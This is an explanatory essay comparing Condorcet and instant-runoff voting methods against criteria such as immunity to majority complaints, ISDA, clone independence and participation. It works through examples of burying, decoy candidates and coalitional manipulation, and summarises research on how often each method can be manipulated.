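River makes answers to complaints easier to find. It accepts exactly one majority against each loser, so with n candidates it accepts n − 1, whereas Ranked Pairs can accept as many as n(n − 1)/2. Voters can answer a complaint by following the accepted defeats from the complainers' candidate back to the winner. Döring and colleagues give a 14-candidate example in which the answers are hard to find without a computer among the majorities Ranked Pairs accepts. Their preliminary simulations suggest that River agrees with Ranked Pairs and with Beat Path more often than those two agree with each other.

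### Why neither immunity nor ISDA implies the other

Smith-IRV satisfies ISDA but can elect a candidate who is not immune. In Green-Armytage's burying example, after B's supporters bury A, B beats C 90 to 10, C beats A 54 to 46, and A beats B 51 to 49. C has only ten first places, so Smith-IRV eliminates C and elects A. The 54 voters who ranked C above A have a complaint, and the only chain from A to C begins with the 51 voters who ranked A above B, too few to answer a complaint from 54.

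B is the only immune candidate on those ballots, so every method that satisfies immunity has to elect B and let the burying succeed.

Conversely, a rule can satisfy immunity but violate ISDA. The rule "elect the immune candidate with the most first places" satisfies immunity by construction. In the election with A, B, C and D, it chooses between A and C. Suppose A has a few more first places than C, and a newcomer joins whom ten of A's supporters put first and everyone else puts last. The newcomer loses to every other candidate 90 to 10, so it is outside the Smith set. The immune candidates are still A and C, but A has lost ten first places, so C may now win, which would violate ISDA.

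Of the methods seriously proposed, Stable Voting comes closest to this. It goes through the immune candidates' majorities over their rivals, from largest to smallest, and elects the first candidate who would also win by the same method if the rival in that matchup were absent. It satisfies ISDA when no two majorities have the same margin, but can violate it when some do. This would rarely matter in a large electorate.

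### Eppley's version and the order of finish

The definition so far concerns only the winner. Eppley's own version also requires the method to produce an order of finish, and every link in the chain that answers a complaint must run from a candidate who finished higher to one who finished lower, so that the published result contains the answer.

Eppley designed Maximize Affirmed Majorities (MAM) to satisfy immunity to majority complaints. MAM is a close relative of Ranked Pairs that uses winning votes and lets voters rank candidates as equals. Its answers to complaints always fit its order of finish, because they consist of accepted majorities and the order of finish respects all of those. According to Electowiki, Eppley first defined the method as the one whose order of finish makes the largest overruled majority as small as possible, and called it "Minimize Thwarted Majorities". In the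 Rock, Paper, Scissors election, the order Rock, Scissors, Paper overrules only the 60 voters who ranked Paper above Rock, and any other order overrules a larger majority.

Beat Path fails Eppley's version in the election with A, B, C and D. It elects C, and the 51 voters who ranked A above C complain. D is the only candidate who beats A, so any answer to them must rely on the 52 voters who ranked D above A. But Beat Path's order of finish is C, A, B, D, which overrules that majority by placing A above D.

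If D's majority over A is a reason not to elect A, A's supporters have a good reply in the 56 voters who ranked A above B and the 54 who ranked B above D. Eppley's extra condition prevents a method from defending its winner with a majority that it has set aside elsewhere. Split Cycle also discards D's majority over A, so the majorities it keeps contain no answer to A's complaint against C, although Döring and colleagues say that they always contain one.

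River is a harder case, and Eppley and Heitzig argued about it on the mailing list. Eppley held that extending River to produce an order of finish was not enough to make it meet his criterion. Heitzig replied that no extension was necessary. River's accepted majorities already form an ordering of the candidates, though often a branching one, and Eppley's notes allowed a method to use such an ordering. In the example, River's accepted majorities put the candidates in the order C, D, A, B. That order includes C over D and D over A, which together answer A's complaint.

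Heitzig seems to have been right about that wording, which covers only complaints against the winner. He accepted that River fails a stronger version on Eppley's website, which also covers complaints against the other candidates. For example, River places D above B, although 54 voters ranked B above D. The only chain from D to B starts with the 52 voters who ranked D above A, and 52 is too few to answer a complaint from 54.

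Very few methods satisfy the stronger version. Holliday and Pacuit report a 1989 result by Thomas Zavist and Tideman about orders of finish in which every candidate can answer complaints from everyone placed lower, using chains that run down the order. A candidate tops such an order exactly when Ranked Pairs can elect that candidate under some way of breaking ties. This helps explain Electowiki's claim that only MAM and very similar methods satisfy Eppley's criterion.

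Eppley also defined a criterion called *immunity from second-place complaints*. A voting method satisfies it if deleting the winner from every ballot and counting again never elects a candidate who beat the original winner head to head. In the example, deleting C leaves a cycle of majorities, A over B, B over D and D over A. D over A is the weakest, so River and Beat Path both elect A. But A beat C 51 to 49, so both methods fail the criterion. A's supporters can complain that their candidate came second and also beat the winner.

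Electowiki describes this criterion as weaker than Eppley's main one. For MAM, the main criterion does imply this one. When MAM's winner drops out, the runner-up wins. If the runner-up had beaten the winner, answering the majority's complaint would require a candidate between first and second place in the order of finish, and there is none. River can meet the winner's version of the main criterion and still fail this one because deleting its winner does not always make the runner-up win. In the example, A wins instead, after finishing third. Heitzig gave a counterexample of his own and agreed that River fails.

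MAM and Beat Path always elect the same candidate when there are three or fewer candidates. Electowiki cites simulations with more candidates, in which Eppley and Norm Petry found that when the two methods disagreed, a majority preferred MAM's winner to Beat Path's more often than the reverse.

### Margins and winning votes

When voters leave candidates unranked, the choice between margins and winning votes can change who is immune. In the earlier election with truncated ballots, A beats C 45 to 43, C beats B 29 to 26, and B beats A 55 to 45.

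If C wins, the complaint comes from the 45 voters who ranked A above C. The chain back to A is C over B, then B over A. Measured by margins, the complaint has a strength of 2 and the links have strengths of 3 and 10, so C is immune. Measured by winning votes, the complaint has a strength of 45 and one link has a strength of only 29, so C is not immune.

If B wins, 29 voters complain that C should have won. The chain from B back to C consists of B's win over A with 55 votes and A's win over C with 45. Both links are stronger than the complaint, so B is immune by winning votes. By margins, B is not immune, because C beats B by 3 votes and A beats C by only 2. A is not immune by either measure.

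The difference comes from the 45 voters who ranked neither B nor C. Heitzig argues that a voter may rank neither of two candidates above the other because she finds them equally good, or because she is undecided and wants to leave the choice to people who know more. He lists ten ways to measure the strength of a majority, which differ partly in which voters they treat as relevant. One is the majority's share of the voters who prefer one of the two candidates to the other. That share is 51% for A over C, 53% for C over B and 55% for B over A, so C is immune, as it is when majorities are measured by margins. Heitzig doubted that the usual mathematical criteria could settle which measure is best.

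Complaints are easier to answer in public when majorities are measured by winning votes rather than margins. If C wins, the organizers have to tell 45 people that 29 people outweigh them because the 29 had a slightly larger lead over their opponents. If B wins, 29 people complain, and every group the organizers cite in reply is larger than theirs. Eppley's version uses winning votes, while Holliday and Pacuit, as well as Döring and colleagues, use margins.

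### Whether the answer is a good one

Heitzig gives the main argument for accepting such a chain as an answer. If 60 voters preferring Paper to Rock is reason enough to replace Rock, then the 75 who prefer Scissors to Paper and the 65 who prefer Rock to Scissors have at least as good a reason to replace Paper and Scissors, respectively. Anyone who applies the reason consistently would have to reject all three candidates. The complaint also gains its supporters little, since Paper is open to the same objection as Rock.

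This argument depends on the strength condition. If Paper had won, the 75 voters who ranked Scissors above Paper could propose replacing any winner if at least 75 voters rank the same rival higher. That rule would install Scissors and stop there, because only 65 voters rank Rock above Scissors. The 60 voters who complain about Rock can't propose a rule that stops at Paper, because any threshold low enough to count their majority also counts the other two.

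Electowiki also gives a reason for preferring larger majorities. Other things being equal, the more people think one candidate is better than another, the more likely they are to be right. This argument is most convincing when voters are judging the same question, such as which applicant would do a job well, and less so when they simply want different things.

A complaining voter might still ask why other people's majorities should matter to her. Any two majorities of the whole electorate have members in common, so each majority in the chain includes some of the complainers. But no complainer agrees with the whole chain, because someone who ranked Rock above Scissors and Scissors above Paper would also have ranked Rock above Paper and would have no complaint. Of the 60 complainers, the 35 whose favorite is Scissors reject the link from Rock to Scissors, and the 25 whose favorite is Paper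 reject the link from Scissors to Paper.

The chain therefore cannot persuade her on the basis of her own ranking. It has force if she says that Paper should have won *because* a majority preferred it to Rock, since that principle supports the other majorities too. If she simply wants Paper instead of Rock, the chain gives her no reason to change her mind. Sixty voters would still choose Paper over Rock in a straight vote, and they would get what they want if they could force that vote and then prevent another. The argument shows that their demand is a poor general rule, but it doesn't show that they have no reason to press it.

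Immunity can also depend on a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other candidate. In an example by Döring and colleagues, candidate c loses only to d and is immune only because of a chain from c through a to d, but every voter ranks a below another candidate, b. Without a, c would not be immune, and it would be hard to tell d's supporters that they lost because of a candidate whom everybody considered worse than b. With suitable tie-breaking, River never uses such a candidate as a link in the middle of a chain, because it never accepts a majority in that candidate's favor. Adding or removing the candidate therefore cannot change the winner under River, but it can under Split Cycle, Ranked Pairs and Beat Path.

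Holliday and Pacuit accept chains as a defense but object to using them to eliminate a candidate. They would find it hard to explain to a candidate's supporters that a chain of other results had eliminated their candidate in favor of someone their candidate beat. Beat Path does this to A in the four-candidate election. A beats C, but C finishes ahead of A because C beats D and D beats A. Split Cycle avoids the problem by counting only direct defeats, but it sometimes leaves more than one winner.

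Organizers who had to defend a result in public would probably not recite a whole chain. They could use only its last link and tell Paper's supporters that Paper lost to Scissors by more than Rock lost to Paper. Anyone can check that against the pairwise table. A similar reply is available for every immune winner, because the complainers' candidate always loses to somebody by at least the margin by which they beat the winner. But this reply establishes only weak immunity, and it would work equally well for D, who lost to all three of the others.

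## What the criteria prove about strategic voting and strategic candidacy

A majority that answers a complaint may consist partly of people who misreported their preferences. Nothing on a ballot shows whether it is sincere, so the Smith criterion, ISDA and immunity to majority complaints all treat false majorities exactly like real ones. Take 100 voters with these true rankings:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
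|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | A | B | C |
| 45 | B | A | C |
| 6 | C | B | A |

B beats A by 51 to 49 and C by 94 to 6, so B is the Condorcet winner. C is outside the Smith set, so a method that satisfies ISDA elects B with or without C.

Now suppose A's 49 supporters bury B by voting A, C, B. C then beats B 55 to 45, while A still beats C 94 to 6 and B still beats A 51 to 49. B's majority over A is the weakest in this cycle, so Ranked Pairs, Beat Path and minimax all elect A. If the 51 voters who ranked B above A complain, the organizers can point to the 94 who ranked A above C and the 55 who ranked C above B. If B won, they could not answer the 55 in the same way, because the only chain from B to C starts with the 51 votes for B over A. If C won, they could not answer the 94 who ranked A above C. A is therefore the only immune candidate, and any method that satisfies immunity to majority complaints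 must reward the burial, as in Green-Armytage's example.

ISDA no longer helps B. Deleting C would still make B the winner, but A's supporters have lifted C into the Smith set.

IRV and Smith-IRV still elect B. Both eliminate C, who has only six first places, and B then beats A 51 to 49. This is clearly the better result if the 49 were lying. But the same ballots could be sincere, and then the 55 voters who prefer C to B would have no adequate answer under either method. No rule that uses only the ballots can elect B in one case and A in the other.

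### Burying as a game between two camps

At least 46 of A's 49 supporters have to bury B for the plan to be sure of working. With 45, C's majority over B only equals B's majority over A, and with fewer, C does not beat B at all. B's 45 supporters can also retaliate by voting B, C, A. The table shows who wins under Ranked Pairs, Beat Path and minimax:

| | B's supporters are sincere | B's supporters bury A |
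|---|---|---|
| **A's supporters are sincere** | B | B |
| **A's supporters bury B** | A | C |

If both camps bury each other's candidate below C, C beats B 55 to 45 and A 51 to 49. Every Condorcet method must then elect C, whom six voters ranked first and the other 94 sincerely ranked last.

Once A's supporters have buried B, B's supporters do best to vote sincerely and accept A, since retaliating elects C. But B's supporters lose nothing by burying A as long as A's supporters are sincere, because B wins anyway. If they convince A's supporters beforehand that they will bury A, A's supporters do better to vote sincerely and accept B. The winner therefore depends on which camp's threat to bury is more believable.

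Quinn's *5 general voting pathologies* describes a similar trap under the Borda count, which awards points for each place on a ballot. In his most extreme version, three camps of about equal size all bury each other's candidates and can elect a fourth candidate with no sincere support. He compares the trap to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The table above looks more like a game of chicken, because each camp gets its worst result when both defect.

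C's six supporters, who prefer B to A, can also defeat the burial. If five of them compromise by ranking B first, C no longer has a majority over B, and B wins. Smith-IRV removes most of the incentive to bury in this election. B wins in three of the four cases and C wins if both camps bury, so A's supporters never gain.

Darlington (2018) argues in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* that a plot like this could not stay secret in a large election, and that the publicity would alienate some of the candidate's supporters and bring out opponents. This seems right about organized plots, but ranking the main rival last is an obvious tactic that partisans could use without instructions. The stronger protection here is that 94% of A's supporters would have to do it.

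### When burying works

If three candidates are in a cycle, Ranked Pairs, Beat Path, River and minimax all elect the one with the smallest defeat. Burying B therefore elects A only if B's majority over A ends up as the weakest of the three. Darlington reaches the same condition by listing all six possible orders of the majorities. When every voter ranks every candidate, it comes down to two requirements:

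- **C's majority over B must be larger than B's majority over A.** The voters who prefer A to B are a minority, so they can't achieve this alone. Even if they all rank C above B, they need help from voters who sincerely rank C, B, A, and there must be more of those voters than B's margin over A. In the example there are six, and the margin is two.
- **A's majority over C must be larger than B's majority over A.** In the example it is 94 against 51.

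The manipulators can affect only the first requirement. If they meet it and the second one fails, they elect C.

This is why Right's 44 supporters elected Left when they buried Center in the 100-voter election. Right beats Left with 52 votes, fewer than Center's 56 against Right. Burying Center doesn't help Left's 36 supporters either. If they all rank Left first, Right second and Center last, Right beats Center 80 to 20 and still beats Left 52 to 48, so Right is the Condorcet winner and is elected.

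A candidate in the middle is not always this safe. If 13 instead of eight of Center's 20 supporters had ranked Right second, Right would have beaten Left 57 to 43, and the same burial by Right's supporters would have elected Right.

The methods that combine pairwise comparison with IRV have the opposite weakness. Burying can change their results because the search for a Condorcet winner uses the lower ranks. This applies even to Darlington's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner, or the IRV winner if there is none, although Darlington calls it invulnerable to this kind of burying because IRV uses only the top ranks. If 15 of Right's 44 supporters bury Center in the original election, Left beats Center 51 to 49 and there is a cycle. Darlington's rule, Smith-IRV and the other three hybrids all then eliminate Center, who has the fewest first places, and elect Right. Under Ranked Pairs, those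 15 voters would change nothing, and 17 or more would elect Left.

With three candidates, burying a Condorcet winner under these hybrids can elect the manipulators' favorite only if that favorite would have won under IRV. The hybrids therefore resist burial well when IRV would elect the Condorcet winner, as in the election between A, B and C, but are vulnerable when IRV would eliminate that candidate.

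Alaska's 2022 special election was a case of the second kind. In the Democracy Reform Primer Series, Edward Foley and Eric Maskin give the ballots as percentages of the electorate. Head to head, Nick Begich beat Mary Peltola 46 to 43 and Sarah Palin 53.5 to 33.5, while Peltola beat Palin 49 to 45. Peltola won under IRV. Under the Condorcet hybrids, she would also have won if a little over 10% of the electorate, all Peltola supporters, had buried Begich below Palin. Ranked Pairs would have required more than 11.5% with margins and more than 12.5% with winning votes. About 25.5% of voters ranked Peltola first and Begich second, enough for the strategy to work under any of these methods.

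They would have run a risk, though. Peltola's margin over Palin was four points and Begich's margin over Peltola was three. If another 1% of voters had ranked Palin above Peltola instead of below her, a successful attack on Begich would have elected Palin under Ranked Pairs with margins.

Foley and Maskin favor a different rule for cycles. A candidate's *diversity score* is the number of different rankings that put the candidate first, counting only rankings that at least 5% of voters submitted. If there is no Condorcet winner, the candidate with the lowest score is dropped, and the remaining candidates are checked for a Condorcet winner. Candidates in the middle tend to score well because their supporters disagree about who comes second. In the Alaska example, the burial raises Peltola's score to three, equal to Begich's, but Palin still has two, so Palin is dropped and Begich beats Peltola.

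Maskin and Robinette proved that this rule resists manipulation when preferences are close enough to a left-right line. But the 5% cutoff comes from elections in Alaska and Maine, so success on those ballots is weak evidence that the rule would work elsewhere. The rule also fails immunity to majority complaints. If 12% of the electorate takes part in the burial, Palin beats Begich by four points, but the chain of wins that should answer her complaint starts with Begich's smaller, three-point win over Peltola.

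### Planted candidates

A's supporters could not have buried B if only A and B had run, so a camp that is narrowly behind has a reason to recruit a decoy like C. The ideal decoy attracts a few voters who would otherwise support B and who rank A last. Such a candidate loses heavily to both A and B and looks harmless. If everyone votes sincerely, ISDA guarantees that C, like any other entrant who loses to the Condorcet winner, does not change the winner.

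Entrants who join the Smith set can still change the winner without being elected, but other criteria cover some of them.

Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other, in any order. **Independence of clones** requires that adding or removing one not change whether a clone wins, or which other candidate wins if none of the clones does. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with Oregon's 1934 election for governor. Peter Zimmerman lost the Republican primary, ran as an independent and took 95,519 votes. Joe Dunne, the Republican nominee, took 86,923, and the Democrat Charles Martin won with 116,677.

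IRV satisfies independence of clones but fails ISDA. The rule "delete everyone outside the Smith set, then elect the candidate with the most first places" satisfies ISDA but fails independence of clones, because clones in a cycle can split their first places. Minimax fails both. In the earlier election that D won under minimax, Rock, Paper and Scissors were clones, and any one of them would have won running alone against D.

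**Independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives** requires that removing a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other candidate never change the winner. This is a natural safeguard when people vote on proposals, since anyone can submit a slightly worse copy of an existing one. The following election has the same structure as a counterexample by Döring and colleagues for Ranked Pairs. W is a copy of X that everybody likes less:

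| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | X | W | Y | Z |
| 28 | Z | X | W | Y |
| 25 | Y | Z | X | W |
| 15 | X | Z | W | Y |

Without W, X beats Y 75 to 25, Y beats Z 57 to 43, and Z beats X 53 to 47. Ranked Pairs skips Z over X and elects X. With W in the race, it first accepts X over W, X over Y and W over Y, then Z over W with 68 votes. It then skips Y over Z, which would form a cycle with Z over W and W over Y, and accepts Z over X, so Z wins. Z's supporters could therefore have beaten X by proposing an inferior copy of X. ISDA doesn't prevent this, because W beats Y and so belongs to the Smith set. W isn't quite a clone of X either, since 15 voters rank Z between them.

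River elects X with or without W. It accepts X's unanimous majority over W at the start and never accepts a majority for W over another candidate. X's majority over any third candidate Y is at least as large as W's majority over Y, so River considers X's first, given suitable tie-breaking. If River accepts X's majority, or has already accepted another defeat of Y, it must skip W's majority over Y. If River skips X's majority because accepted majorities already lead from Y to X, they also lead on to W, so W's majority over Y would complete a cycle too.

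Döring and colleagues extend this beyond unanimous dominance. W also has no effect on River's result if X does at least as well as W against every other candidate and X's margin over W is at least as large as any other margin involving W. The extension seems more useful for public elections, where it would be surprising if every voter preferred one candidate to another.

**Composition consistency** is a stronger version of independence of clones. It requires a method to choose the best group of clones and then the best member of that group, by the same rule each time. Berker and colleagues show the difference with 12 voters, where P1 and P2 are clones:

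- 3 voters rank P1, P2, Q, R
- 2 rank P2, P1, Q, R
- 4 rank Q, R, P2, P1
- 3 rank R, P2, P1, Q

IRV eliminates P2, then R, and elects P1. If only one of the clones had run, IRV would have elected that clone, so the result respects independence of clones. But a party that nominated both would win with P1, even though nine of the 12 voters prefer P2. Most of the party's own voters do not share that preference. Tideman's alternative method also elects P1, even though it satisfies ISDA. P2 is the only candidate immune to majority complaints, so methods that satisfy immunity elect P2.

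They don't always do so. In another example from the same paper, Beat Path declares a tie between two clones although eight of 15 voters prefer one to the other, because a chain through other candidates outweighs that majority. Clones always have identical results against every outsider, which creates ties in Ranked Pairs. The method satisfies composition consistency if it breaks ties by following one particular voter's ballot, but this gives that voter extra power.

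| Method | ISDA | Clones | Pareto-dominated alternatives | Composition consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| Ranked Pairs | passes | passes, with suitable tie-breaking | fails | passes, with one voter breaking ties |
| Beat Path | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Split Cycle | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| River | passes, with suitable tie-breaking | passes, with suitable tie-breaking | passes, with suitable tie-breaking | fails |

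Berker and colleagues also show how to make almost any method composition-consistent, by running it first on the groups of clones and then inside the winning group. The modified method keeps the Smith criterion but can lose ISDA. If a voter ranks a candidate from outside the Smith set between two candidates who would otherwise be clones, those two no longer count as clones. Removing the outside candidate would make them clones again and change how the count proceeds.

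Candidates can also manipulate an election by withdrawing. Bhaskar Dutta and colleagues proved in 2001 that only a dictatorship both elects a unanimous favorite and never gives a candidate a reason to withdraw when everyone else is running. Their result assumes that candidates like themselves best but may rank the others in any order. Berker and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that candidates prefer the winner to be as close to them as possible, measured by the smallest group of clones that contains both. Under that assumption, independence of clones ensures that no candidate does better by dropping out.

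Candidates may not believe it, however. In the 12-voter example under IRV, P1's worst result from running is a win for R, which happens if Q drops out, while P1's best result from withdrawing is a win for P2. To see that running is still the right choice, P1 has to compare the two options while holding the other candidates' decisions fixed. A composition-consistent method makes this easier, because candidates can wait to decide until their group has won. Berker and colleagues suggest that such doubt may be one reason American parties still hold primaries before IRV elections.

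### What electing Condorcet winners costs

*Later-no-harm* requires that a voter never hurt a candidate by adding others lower down on her ballot. IRV satisfies it, because it looks at a lower choice only after eliminating everyone above it. Every Condorcet method fails it, and nine voters are enough to prove this:

- one ranks A then B, and two rank only A
- one ranks B then C, and two rank only B
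- one ranks C then A, and two rank only C

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 4 to 3. Suppose the method elects A, if necessary by a tie-breaking rule. If the two voters who listed only A now add C as their second choice, C beats B 5 to 4 and still beats A 4 to 3. C is the Condorcet winner and must win, so those two voters have made their favorite lose by naming a second choice. If the method had elected B or C, that candidate's supporters could have made the same mistake.

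This gives voters a reason to withhold their second choices. In an example of Quinn's, 35 voters rank A then B, 25 rank B then A, and 40 rank only C. A beats both rivals and wins under any Condorcet method. If B's 25 supporters leave A off their ballots, C beats A 40 to 35, B beats C 60 to 40, and A beats B 35 to 25. Ranked Pairs then elects B if it uses winning votes, but still elects A if it uses margins. If A's supporters respond by leaving off B, C beats both and wins, and 60 voters get their last choice.

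IRV discourages B's supporters from trying this because it eliminates B first, and C then beats A without their second choices. But IRV also eliminates candidates in the center for lack of first places, which is called the center squeeze. Quinn argues that a method cannot fully solve one problem without creating the other, because the ballots look the same in both, though he considers the center squeeze worse.

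Supporters of later-no-harm can reasonably say that voters should be able to rank honestly without worrying that a lower choice will hurt their favorite. But a guarantee may not be enough to persuade voters to rank more candidates. In the Alaska election, 30% of voters ranked only one of the three candidates, even though a second choice couldn't hurt the first under IRV.

The other cost concerns *participation*, the requirement that nobody get a worse result by voting sincerely than by staying home. When a method violates it, theorists speak of the no-show paradox. Darlington discusses an example by Hannu Nurmi with 19 voters:

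- 5 rank D, B, C, A
- 4 rank B, C, A, D
- 4 rank C, A, B, D
- 3 rank A, D, B, C
- 3 rank A, D, C, B

Minimax and Ranked Pairs both elect B. Four of the voters rank the candidates C, A, B, D. If three of these four stay home, A wins, and they prefer A to B. If all four vote but list only C and A, the winner is C, their favorite.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four candidates and 25 voters, every Condorcet method violates participation in some election, meaning that a voter gets a better result by staying home than by voting sincerely. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016), Brandt, Geist and Peters reduced the number of voters to 12, using a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. Their proof starts by supposing that some Condorcet method always satisfies participation. Two voters rank A > B > D > C, two rank D > C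 > A > B, three rank B > D > C > A, and three rank C > A > B > D. Swapping A with D and B with C leaves this set of ballots unchanged, so the cases where D or C wins mirror those where A or B wins, and the proof only needs to consider the latter.

1. Two voters who rank A, B, C, D join. The winner must still be A or B, or they would have done better to stay home.
2. Suppose it is A. Two of the voters who rank B, D, C, A leave, and one who ranks A, C, D, B joins. A must still win, since those leaving ranked A last and the newcomer ranks A first. But C now beats everyone 6 to 5, which is a contradiction. So B won in step 1.
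3. Go back to the 12 voters of step 1. One who ranks D, C, A, B leaves, and B must still win. Two who rank C, A, B, D also leave. They must not gain from leaving, so the winner is B or D.
4. Suppose it is B. Two voters who rank B, A, D, C join, so B must still win. But A now beats everyone.
5. Suppose it is D. One voter who ranks A, B, C, D leaves and three who rank D, C, B, A join, so D must still win. But B now beats everyone.

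Every case ends in a contradiction, so no such method exists. But with four candidates and up to 11 voters, the program found a Condorcet method that satisfies participation. The method always elects a member of the Smith set, and it is a lookup table with 1,204,215 entries. A small committee could use it, though its members would probably want a rule they could explain.

With three candidates, some Condorcet methods satisfy participation. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, by Brandt, Dong and Peters, shows that minimax does, given suitable tie-breaking, and so do Ranked Pairs, Beat Path and Split Cycle, which all coincide with minimax when there are three candidates. The paper also proves that any Condorcet method whose result stays the same when every ballot is duplicated must elect a minimax winner if it satisfies participation. The Condorcet-IRV hybrids sometimes elect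 somebody else, so they fail participation even with three candidates. IRV fails too, so the no-show paradox is no reason to prefer it to Condorcet methods.

Darlington thinks the paradox hardly matters in practice. Nurmi's example contains two cycles, and the voters who stay home would need to know almost exactly how everyone else was going to vote. If they guessed wrong, they would waste their votes, and even if they guessed right, they would get only their second choice. These are good reasons to doubt that many people would abstain on purpose, but they are less convincing about leaving candidates off the ballot, which is easy to do and in the example elects those voters' favorite.

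Voters can also hurt themselves without voting strategically. Brandt and colleagues consider participation obviously desirable wherever voting is voluntary. If the three voters in Nurmi's example had voted sincerely and then studied the ballots, they would have been right to feel cheated. A losing campaign could show them that their votes had defeated A, and pointing to a chain of majorities would not make that easy to explain.

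## How often coalitions can manipulate each method

In the 100-voter election between Left, Center and Right, nine of Left's supporters can change the winner under IRV, and 15 of Right's supporters can do so under Smith-IRV. No group can do so under Ranked Pairs. In the election where A's 49 supporters bury B, the burial works under Ranked Pairs, but no group can change the winner under IRV or Smith-IRV. Choosing between the methods on this basis requires knowing which kind of election is more common.

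The **coalitional manipulation rate** is the share of elections in which a coalition could replace the sincere winner with a candidate all its members prefer. The coalition can be any size, and its members don't have to cast the same ballot, but everyone else votes sincerely.

### Where the elections come from

The rate depends heavily on which elections researchers count. They get them from four main sources:

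- **Impartial culture.** Each voter picks one of the possible rankings at random, all with equal probability. In a large electorate this leaves the candidates almost tied, so researchers usually treat it as a worst case.
- **Perturbed culture.** Each voter adopts one fixed ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced this model in 1967 to study majority cycles. Under impartial culture, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner stays above zero however large the electorate grows. With any θ above zero, it shrinks to nothing.
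- **Spatial models.** Voters and candidates get random positions on one or more issues, and voters prefer the candidates closest to them. With one issue, this is the familiar left-right line.
- **Real preferences.** François Durand, a researcher at Nokia Bell Labs, uses ballots from 162 American IRV elections collected by the organization FairVote. He also uses 2,243 sets of films that the same Netflix users had rated. He makes several copies of each, breaking ties and filling gaps in the rankings at random.

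### Why IRV resists coalitions

In *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, Durand (2025) worked out how large θ has to be before a method becomes safe. Suppose there are m candidates and X tops the fixed ranking. In a large electorate, X gets about θ + (1 − θ)/m of the first places. About (1 − θ)/2 of the voters prefer any given rival Y to X, since half of those who choose at random do.

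Under plurality, these voters can elect Y if they outnumber X's supporters. That happens when θ is below (m − 2)/(3m − 2), which is 0.2 with four candidates. As the electorate grows, the manipulation rate converges exponentially fast to 100% below this threshold and to zero above it.

In a two-round system, the coalition has to get two candidates past X in the first round, because Y would lose a runoff against X. This takes more votes, so the threshold is lower, at (m − 3)/(5m − 3), or about 0.06 with four candidates. IRV's threshold is zero, so a large enough electorate is almost certainly safe from coalitions if voters lean even slightly towards the fixed ranking.

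Durand explains this with the *Super Condorcet Winner*, his term for a candidate whose share of first places is above average in every group of two or more candidates that includes them. They need more than half of the first places against any one rival, more than a third against any two, and so on. Because they beat each rival one-on-one, they are also a Condorcet winner.

Suppose X is a Super Condorcet Winner and a coalition tries to elect Y under IRV. For Y to win, IRV must eliminate X while Y is still in the race. If k candidates remain in that round, more than 1/k of the voters sincerely rank X above all the others, including Y. These voters have no reason to help Y, so they have not changed their ballots. X's total is therefore still above average, and IRV cannot eliminate X because it eliminates the candidate with the lowest total.

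The same candidate is safe under the four Condorcet-IRV hybrids. A majority prefers X to Y and takes no part in the manipulation, so X still beats Y on the altered ballots. If Y is in the Smith set, so is X, and X cannot be eliminated before Y. Benham's method could elect Y only after eliminating X, which is impossible for the same reason.

In the election where A's supporters bury B, B is a Super Condorcet Winner, with 45 of the 100 first places and majorities over both rivals. Center is not a Super Condorcet Winner because it has only 20 of the 100 first places, which is less than a third. No candidate who loses to a center squeeze can be one, since IRV always elects a Super Condorcet Winner when ballots are sincere.

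Durand found a Super Condorcet Winner in 94.1% of the Netflix profiles and 96.2% of the FairVote profiles. Coalitions could manipulate IRV in only 4.1% and 3.7% of profiles, respectively. A Super Condorcet Winner also protects the hybrids, so coalitions can manipulate them in at most 6% of the Netflix profiles and 3.8% of the FairVote ones.

The FairVote figures assume that voters ranked the candidates sincerely, but those voters knew that IRV would count their ballots. If some of them had already compromised, IRV's true rate could be higher.

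IRV is less impressive when the candidates are almost tied. Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush proved in 1996 that under impartial culture the rate tends to 100% for minimax, plurality and Borda as the electorate grows. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, proved the same for the two-round system with four or more candidates. For IRV, they found a limit below 100% for any fixed number of candidates:

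| Candidates | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV's limiting rate | 16.9% | 34.7% | 49.9% | 62.2% | 78.5% | 88.0% | 96.2% |

The paper proves that, under impartial culture, a large electorate without a Super Condorcet Winner is almost always manipulable. When the candidates are nearly tied, a very small share of the voters can control the order of elimination. Some members of the coalition vote so that the candidates it does not need are eliminated first. The rest spread their first-place votes so that each remaining rival finishes just ahead of the sincere winner. As the electorate grows, the manipulability rate therefore approaches the probability that no Super Condorcet Winner exists, which the paper computes numerically and checks against simulated elections.

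### How the Condorcet methods compare

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) extended the thresholds to the other standard ranked methods. Ranked Pairs, Beat Path, minimax and Split Cycle all have a threshold of 1/7, regardless of the number of candidates.

The figure comes from burying, in which a coalition that wants to elect Y instead of the Condorcet winner X ranks some third candidate Z above X. But X keeps the support of everybody who sincerely prefers X to both Y and Z. If those voters always outnumber the ones who prefer Y to X, Z's false majority over X can never be large enough for Y to win.

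In perturbed culture, a share θ + (1 − θ)/3 of voters prefers X to both rivals, and a share (1 − θ)/2 prefers Y to X. The first share is larger when θ is above 1/7, or equivalently when X beats each rival by more than about 57% to 43%.

The table gives the thresholds for three, five and ten candidates. A lower number is better. Black's method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

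| Method | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV and the Condorcet-IRV hybrids | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round system | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Ranked Pairs, Beat Path, minimax, Split Cycle | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Black's method | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plurality | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

With three candidates, Ranked Pairs does no better than plurality. It pulls ahead only as more candidates enter.

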